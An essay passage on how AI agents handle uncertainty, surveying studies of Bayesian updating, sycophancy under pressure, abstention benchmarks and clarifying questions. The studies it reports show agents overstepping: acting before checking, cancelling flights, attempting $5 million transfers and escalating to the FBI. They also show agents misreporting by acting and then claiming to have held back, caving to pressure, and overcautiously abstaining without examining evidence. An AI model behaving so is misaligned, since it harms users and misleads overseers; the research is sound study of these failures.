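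Every model revised too little. For the models reported in detail, the slope of actual against expected change, which plays the same role as λ, was between 0.30 and 0.48. An agent with a slope of 0.48 would treat the log showing no reads as if its likelihood ratio were 3 instead of 10. Its odds would rise from 19 to 1 to about 57 to 1, and it would keep a volume it should delete.

Language models in general may not be conservative. The models tested had at most about 15 billion parameters and were trained only to predict text. Some of the underreaction may also come from the measurement, because the probability of a string of words depends on its phrasing, and the underreaction was greater when the evidence sentence was itself improbable. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that large models approximate Bayesian updating fairly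 well by default, though every model departed from it, even when told to follow it.

Training can bring a model closer to Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred, for five rounds. The version trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time. The version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and the untrained one did little better than chance. The comparison favours a model trained on the assistant's own recommendations, but that model's errors also tended to follow the assistant's ranking. When it was wrong, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. The assistant's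 recommendations are reasonable guesses from the evidence so far, whereas a true answer may look arbitrary on that evidence. A model trained on true answers may therefore learn less about how much the evidence supports.

### Giving up a good answer

A model can also give its own prior too little weight. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how models respond when a tool, another model or a user proposes an answer. In one example, a calculator returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, although the answer is 127. They compared each model's answers with and without a proposal, in over ten million trials with twelve models.

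A Bayesian multiplies its full prior odds by the likelihood ratio. On the arithmetic problems, the models behaved as if they first raised their prior odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65. With a power of 0.4, odds of 19 to 1 would count as only about 3 to 1 before the proposal had any effect. The same proposals could therefore improve a weak model and harm a strong one, because the strong model was discounting more accurate knowledge.

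Checking the proposal didn't reliably help. In logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the wrong proposals they had correctly rejected when asked only to judge them. The program that runs an agent may therefore need a rule that discards any proposal the agent has found to be wrong. The models were also more easily misled by wrong answers they were already likely to give. This makes a second copy of the same model a weak check, because it tends to make the same mistakes and its agreement isn't independent evidence.

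Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both stubbornness and oversensitivity in one model. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, and measured its confidence from its log-probabilities. They then gave it advice from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. They also either showed Gemma its first answer or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions.

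Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. With opposing advice, the figures were 39% and 85%. Seeing the first answer raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, which amounts to double counting because the answer came from knowledge that Gemma still had. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so Gemma wasn't simply copying the text it was shown. An agent that rereads "volume 17 is unused" in its own notes may grow more confident in the same way.

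Opposing advice had the reverse effect. With its first answer hidden, Gemma changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule required when the adviser disagreed, but only 1.10 times as much when the adviser agreed. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% and it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take its confidence to 37%, and it would switch. On a two-way question, advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy gives no information, yet Gemma usually switched in response to it if its confidence was below about 77%.

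Hiding a model's earlier answer removes the first error but not the second. After opposing advice, Gemma was 0.30 less confident than an ideal Bayesian when its answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, the two errors partly cancelled, and Gemma was 0.09 more confident than the ideal. GPT-4o showed the same two errors, though both models are now old. These results don't contradict the ones on conservatism, because Imran and colleagues' models read a plain statement, whereas Gemma learned that somebody disagreed with its answer.

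### Evidence and pressure

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Kumaran and colleagues think it can't fully explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement as well as disagreement. Training on human preferences may still have contributed, since it can reward a model for deferring to people who object.

An agent deciding whether to delete a volume should sometimes defer to what people tell it. If the owner says she needs the volume, her objection is strong evidence that it is in use, because she would be much less likely to object if it were unused. If a manager tells the agent to stop worrying and delete the volume, and would say so whether or not anybody used it, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the demand is not evidence either way, even when repeated. The manager's authority may change what the agent is allowed to do, but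 it shouldn't change the agent's credence that the volume is unused.

In many experiments, a message contains both a reason and a demand, so either could have caused a model to change its answer. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) separates the two by giving a model four versions of each scenario: with new evidence, with pressure, with both and with neither. One scenario is about whether a patient should receive antibiotics. The versions without evidence instead include a remark that points the same way but is irrelevant to the question, and the versions without pressure mention the same person but include no demand. The effect of pressure is the average change it causes with and without the evidence, and the effect of evidence is calculated the same way.

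The researchers tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 36 scenarios, and Gemma 3 12B on 12 of them. The comparison between models often changed when the researchers changed the control, the sampling settings or the answer format. Instructions to resist pressure sometimes made a model move away from what the person wanted. That is also a mistake, because a demand that contains no information isn't a reason to move in either direction. A test that counted only how often a model gave in would score this as an improvement.

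Good evidence in the prompt doesn't protect a model from user pressure. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026), such evidence often made the 19 models tested more accurate when the question was neutral. But when the user stated a view that contradicted the evidence, many models moved towards that view. Appeals to authority and plain statements of belief did the most damage to many of the stronger models.

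The wording of the pressure also affects how often a model gives up a right answer. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tried 12 ways of applying pressure to three small models. On average, the new wordings made the models give up right answers less often than the standard one did, by 13, 22 and 29 percentage points. For one model, the rates for individual wordings ranged from 22 points below the standard to 8 points above it. A figure for how easily a model gives in therefore means little without the wording used.

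More capable models may be better at resisting social pressure. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) had a model discuss moral questions with other agents and varied how many opposed it. Less capable models shifted almost in proportion to the opposition, while more capable ones largely held their position even when everyone disagreed. The more capable models were most confident when some, but not all, of the other agents opposed them, which is hard to justify unless the opponents' arguments were bad enough to count as evidence for the model's own view. Whether the models were right to hold firm depends on where the other agents' opinions came from. Disagreement from several people who examined a question separately is good evidence that an agent is wrong, but disagreement from several copies of one model may be little better than a single opinion.

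## When an AI agent should act, check, ask or hold back

In an experiment like RiskEval, a wrong guess loses the model points but doesn't affect the next question. An agent's mistakes can outlast the job. Its steps depend on one another, and it may meet its first reason for doubt halfway through. Besides answering or abstaining, it can look something up, ask somebody, or take a step that it can later undo.

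### Doubt in the middle of a job

Suppose the maintenance agent is deleting twenty volumes because of their names. At the twelfth, it gets an error because a live program is using the volume. This is a reason to doubt the naming rule, and therefore the eleven deletions the agent has already made. If the error had come at the first volume, the agent could have stopped before deleting anything. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that help is most valuable before an irreversible action. A measure of an agent's doubt therefore has to be timely as well as accurate.

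Small risks also build up over a job, as they did for the guardrail that allowed a 10% risk on every turn. But multiplying each step's chance of success gives the chance of finishing the job only if the steps are independent, which they rarely are. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time. Multiplying gives a 1/4 chance that both succeed. If both succeed whenever the same coin lands heads, the true chance is 1/2. If one needs heads and the other needs tails, it is 0. An agent that reports 50% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but you can't work out its chance of finishing the job from those reports alone.

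One remedy is to have the agent repeatedly estimate, as it works, how likely the whole task is to succeed. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, 300 HotpotQA questions and up to six steps for each. After every step, the model estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. They compared these estimates with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken.

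| Estimate | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated probability | 0.125 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability, rescaled using past results | 0.028 | 0.588 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046 | 0.562 |

Rescaling fixed most of the calibration error but didn't help separate the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. Across four models and three experiments, one of them with up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step count did. The step count is informative because long runs usually fail. 77% of the runs that took exactly three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of the 15 that reached the limit. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run. Lin and colleagues tested a few setups to demonstrate their method, so the results don't show that stated confidence is useless in every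 agent.

### Five choices and what favours each

The maintenance agent that knows only the name `test-copy-old` is 95% sure that the volume is unused. Suppose archiving a copy of the data subtracts 0.1 units of value but reduces the loss from a wrong deletion from 99 to 1. Suppose also that opening the log subtracts 0.02, and interrupting the owner, who certainly knows the answer, subtracts 0.2. The values below use the same gains and losses as before.

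| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Delete now | −4 |
| Archive a copy, then delete | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |
| Open the log, then decide | 0.455 − 0.02 ≈ 0.44 |
| Ask the owner, then decide | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| Leave the volume alone | 0 |

The agent should archive the data so that the step can be reversed. If it has nowhere to put a copy, it should ask the owner. If the owner is on holiday, it should open the log, and if there is no log, it should stop. An agent that was 99.9% sure would do better to delete now (0.90) than to ask (about 0.80), because the answer would almost never change its decision.

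How an agent should respond to doubt depends on the kind of doubt as well as the amount. If an instruction is underspecified, the agent should ask the person who gave it. If the doubt is about a fact that this person may not know either, the agent should look it up or pass the decision to someone who does know. If a tool returns odd results, the agent should query it again or try another source, and if an early mistake has spread to later steps, the agent should go back to it. The agent can't tell which of these problems it has from a single confidence figure. Zhang and colleagues add that most methods for managing an agent's doubt address whether to call a tool, but not what to do when the tool's output is wrong.

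Two jobs can also be equally likely to fail but need different treatment. In one, a cheap question would put everything right, while in the other the damage is already done. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that an agent should estimate how much it would gain by stepping in, written here for a possible intervention *i*:

$$A_i = EU(\text{intervene with } i) - EU(\text{carry on})$$

An agent that stopped whenever its risk of failure passed a fixed level would interrupt people in the second job for no benefit.

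An agent can keep working after it asks a question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who has handed a task to each of several agents and can answer their questions only now and then. An agent can submit its question, carry on with the work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer in the company's records first. The maintenance agent could keep reading the logs of other volumes while it waited for an answer about this one.

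### AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of whether agents hold back at the right time. It has 263 pairs of tasks, and the tasks in each pair differ in a single detail of the instruction, the tools or the data. The agent should go ahead with one task, but the changed detail means it should refuse the other or ask for clarification. In one pair, for example, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing on it. It should hold back in the task where the file is dated 2024 but the official register gives 2025.

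An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. One that acts at random can't score more than 25% on average. The tasks run in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, of which 176 make changes and the rest only look up or verify information. When the agent should change something, a program checks whether it took the critical action, and a language model judges whether its final message was a refusal or a question. When the task asks only for a report, the language model alone decides. A language model generated the tasks, but three people who each reviewed 100 pairs rated 94–98% of them well designed.

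Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, once on each task.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should hold back | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The two best models got almost the same score, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at acting, while Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting. Models that did well on one task in a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to do well on the other (the average correlation was −0.10). If this is right, making agents better at finishing tasks won't by itself make them better at recognizing when to stop. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini improved at holding back, but newer versions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek got better at acting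 and worse at holding back.

The type of problem made a large difference. Averaged over the 17 models, the results by category were:

| Reason to hold back | When the agent can find it | Both correct |
|---|---|---|
| The tools can't do the job | At the start | 67% |
| A critical tool fails | Midway | 56% |
| An unexpected risk appears | Midway | 55% |
| The instruction lacks a detail | At the start | 51% |
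| The instruction has several readings | At the start | 39% |
| The action is high-stakes | At the start | 36% |
| The instruction contradicts itself | At the start | 33% |
| The evidence conflicts | Midway | 28% |

Whether a problem was visible at the start or appeared midway didn't predict how hard it was. Agents coped best when something was missing or broken in their tools, which usually produces an obvious obstacle. Conflicting evidence doesn't block the next step, so an agent can pick one source and continue. This is worrying for an agent that should act only on strong knowledge, because conflict between sources is one of the clearest signs that its knowledge is weak.

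A surgeon stops to read the notes before removing a kidney because the operation can't be undone. In these tests, however, the agents behaved as though the threshold for acting were the same for moving money as for writing a report. The judge counted 63% of their final messages as refusals on tasks that would change something, and 62% on requests for information only. Seven of the 17 models refused less often when an action would change something.

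An agent can have evidence of a problem in its context without that evidence affecting what it does next, so further checking wouldn't have fixed most of the failures. Where the problem appeared midway, the agent had already received evidence of it from a tool in 74% of the cases it got wrong, but carried on anyway. Kawada and Kellis's models similarly adopted wrong proposals that they could reject when asked only to judge them.

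### Acting first and noticing afterwards

In 19.7% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent went ahead with the work and raised no objection. In another 17.8%, it took no critical action but didn't say that anything was wrong, so a user might think the job was done. Liu and colleagues count these silent halts as failures, although giving them partial credit barely changes the ranking of the models.

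In the rarest (2.6%) and most dangerous failure, the agent acts and then tells the user that it held back. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the runs where it should have left something unchanged.

A related mistake is to act before finding the problem. In one task, a user asks the agent to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agent should first check that it can make the new booking. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then correctly pointed out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, which left the user with no flight. In another task, three models tried to send $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money in it.

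Agents can also act on a premise that they never check. In Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, a model runs a small vending-machine business that pays a fee of $2 a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, failed to fill the machine, and decided to close the business. The simulation had no way to close it, so the fee continued. The agent assumed that the business no longer existed and tried to report the charges to the FBI as a financial crime. But a routine fee is what one would expect if the business were still open, so the charges were evidence against the agent's assumption. It could have checked by sending one message to ask why the fee had continued.

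### Newer models and better scaffolding

*HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 60 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same instruction, but in one the environment makes it impossible to carry out. GPT-6 Astra recognized 81.7% of the impossible tasks and got both tasks right in 70% of the pairs. Claude Opus 5 scored 60% and 38.3% on these measures, and Mistral Large 3 scored 6.7% and 3.3%. These scores aren't directly comparable with AgentAbstain's because the tasks are different, but newer models still vary widely.

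Telling a model to abstain when appropriate wasn't enough. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna recognized 41 of the 60 impossible tasks, up from 37, but completed 38 of the possible ones, down from 41. Differences this small could be chance, though they fit the usual pattern in which a general call for caution makes a model more reluctant to act, whether or not the task is possible.

Luo and colleagues had more success by changing the scaffolding, the software around the model. Their system repeatedly studied the agent's failures, revised the scaffolding, and created new tasks aimed at the agent's remaining weaknesses. The revised scaffolding had the agent decide whether it could resolve a doubt, reconcile sources that disagreed, and check all the constraints together before any consequential action. GPT-5.6 Luna then recognized 83.3% of the impossible tasks, up from 61.7%, and completed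 76.7% of the possible ones, up from 68.3%. The same scaffolding raised recognition of impossible tasks by an average of 15.3 percentage points across 19 other models. The main drawback was that the cost of running a typical model roughly doubled.

This is good evidence that the models already have some of the needed ability and that the surrounding software can bring it out. But the tests cover only problems that an agent can discover from its environment, and a missing instruction may leave no sign there.

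### When the instruction leaves something out

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions for each of 48 computing tasks in six ways, making the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data is off limits) either vague or missing. They ran five models in four kinds of scaffolding, three times on every version, for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and kept to its original rules.

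| Instruction | Finished | Kept the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Vague goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Vague context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Vague rules | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing rules | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal usually fails to finish, and somebody will notice, but one that doesn't know the rules breaks them and still finishes as often as ever. The 4.7% figure is harsh because the test scored agents on rules nobody had told them. The row for vague rules is fairer because those instructions at least hinted at a restriction, and the agents still broke the rules more than half the time.

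The agents rarely asked questions when their instructions were incomplete. They did so in 8.5–10.7% of runs with three of the four kinds of scaffolding, and in 26.6% with the fourth. Changing the scaffolding affected how often they asked more than changing the model did.

Nobody answered the agents' questions in the experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they substituted the same system's average result on the complete instruction. By this estimate, the success rate would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when goals were missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when rules were missing. The estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that one reply restores everything the instruction left out.

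An agent without a goal is likely to be unsure what to produce, but an agent that has never heard of a rule may have no doubt that would lead it to ask. If the company forgets to mention that the legal department's volumes must stay, the agent can be certain that one of them is unused and still be wrong to delete it. People who write instructions should therefore put the restrictions in first, as Huang and colleagues recommend. The agent can also ask whether a rule applies before any irreversible action, even if it has no particular reason to suspect one.

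### Asking a useful question

A question is useful if its answer is likely to change what the agent does. Lin and colleagues describe a standard way of choosing one, which picks the question *q* whose answer *A* is expected to reduce uncertainty about the user's intention θ the most, given the history *h* so far:

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \; I(\theta; A_q \mid h)$$

If the company has two old test volumes and is equally likely to mean either, asking "Which one should I delete?" gives the agent 1 bit of information. Asking "Do you want me to delete the old test volume?" gives it none, because the answer will be yes in both cases. Some uncertainty doesn't matter, though, so the value of information can be a better guide than the number of bits. If both volumes are empty and unused, for example, the agent gains little by finding out which one the company meant.

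Without training, current models don't reliably judge when to ask for clarification or what to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They trained a model with two separate rewards. One was higher if the user's reply to a question made the right answer more probable according to a fixed reference model, and the other depended on whether the query needed clarification. Their seven-billion-parameter model did better than the strongest alternative they tested, which used a larger model.

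How often an agent asks is, by itself, a poor measure of how well it decides when to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decides correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, including those where the instruction is already clear. Other methods ask at similar rates but make noticeably worse decisions, because some of their questions are unnecessary.

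### Holding back too often

Some newer models abstain far too often. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents use four decades of satellite images to answer questions about changes in land, and can always reply that the evidence is insufficient. The table shows how often they gave that reply on questions they could have answered by recognizing something in the images, and how often they gave it when the evidence really was insufficient.

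| Model | Abstained when the question had an answer | Abstained when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.2% | 35 of 36 runs |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4.6% | 35 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29.7% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.8% | 36 of 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42.9% | 36 of 36 |

The last three models usually gave up after two or three tool calls, mostly without looking at any images. When they did answer such questions, they typically made five to ten calls. Their knowledge was weak only because they hadn't used the available evidence, so they should have checked it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each missed only one of the unanswerable runs while answering nearly everything else, so being cautious didn't require abstaining this often.

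A high rate of abstention may also be a general habit. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, with the option to abstain. When the choices included the right answer, one model never abstained and another abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right answer with a wrong one raised abstention by an average of only 5 percentage points. A model that lacks knowledge of the subject has reason to abstain in either version, but most of the variation evidently came from the models' general tendency to answer.

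Prompts can create the same habit. In experiments on open models, *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that naming an "abstain" reply in the instructions raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 made almost no difference. A developer who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the models were weighing the risk.

Unnecessary questions can also make necessary ones less effective, though this doesn't show up in a single run. Somebody who has approved a hundred harmless deletions will probably read the next request less carefully. Hill's rule requires more secure beliefs when more is at stake. It would limit this problem if developers also accepted less secure beliefs when less is at stake, and let agents take minor, reversible steps without asking.

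### What developers ask of their models

Microsoft's guideline *Scope services when in doubt* advises designers to have a system ask, or offer less, when it is unsure of the user's goal. If an assistant doesn't know whom to call, asking "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" can be less disruptive than calling the wrong person.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude says that waiting for a person during a long task can waste a lot of time. Anthropic wants Claude to reduce the delay by asking a question and working on something else, or by making choices that are clear and reversible. But it asks for special caution with potentially destructive actions, and says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. Claude may also report that it can't see how to do a task as specified. Anthropic doesn't treat unhelpfulness as automatically safe, and considers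 excessive caution a real drawback.

OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, presents asking as a trade-off between the harm a wrong assumption could do and the burden a question puts on the user. In ordinary conversation, the model should usually attempt the request and mention what further information would help, unless a mistake would be too harmful. OpenAI expects agents to take more care and to minimize any irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The Spec also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong.

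The two companies largely agree. Both want the model to weigh interruptions against mistakes, and both single out actions that can't be undone. Anthropic gives more attention to how an agent can keep working while it waits, and OpenAI to how a model should word its doubts. But a model can't use OpenAI's ranking to decide when to answer unless it also knows how much worse a confident error is than no answer, and both companies leave that largely to the model's judgement. Their guidance also depends on the model distinguishing reversible actions from irreversible ones, which AgentAbstain suggests the models of early 2026 didn't do reliably.

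### What confident answers do to people

Asking a person helps only if the person is still willing to doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants faced six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI system, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

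In the first experiment, people said "I don't know" 36% of the time without access to the AI and 6% of the time with it. In a repeat that used prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100, while their share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, those with AI consulted it slightly less and got 17% of answers right instead of 10%. They still said "I don't know" only 2% of the time, so they lost about 6 cents per question on average, although declining to answer would have cost them nothing. When the researchers repeated the payoffs before every question, people with AI said "I don't know" 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. Showing the AI's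 advice automatically, as many search engines now do, had much the same effect as letting people request it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance on a good tool can't explain the change, because the tool was bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad at these questions. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has some reason to trust one about a film, and three newer models often answered all but the hardest question correctly. The experiments therefore show that a fluent wrong answer can remove a justified doubt, but not that people defer irrationally in general. Losing that doubt is a problem if the person is supposed to catch an agent's mistakes.

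Displaying a system's confidence, an obvious remedy, can also make its wrong answers seem more accurate. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Many of the answers came with a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. High confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, for both right and wrong answers. This effect was small, but about as large as the effect of the answer being right. When people learned that an answer was wrong, they lost more trust if it had been shown with high confidence.

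People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. Some of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed took "85%" to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she didn't need to. Someone who believes this will check an agent's confident answers least, even when they are wrong.

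*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study in which hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI system's answers but did not make their decisions more accurate. The participants seem to have discounted good and bad answers alike. People need some way to tell which answers to doubt, and stating the evidence can give them one. Many of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted to know what a confidence score was based on.

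The maintenance agent could therefore tell the volume's owner: "This volume is probably unused, but I'm judging only by its name. I haven't opened the access logs, and I can't restore the data after deleting it." The owner may not know how to interpret "95%", but she can tell from this message what the agent hasn't checked and whether she knows something it doesn't.
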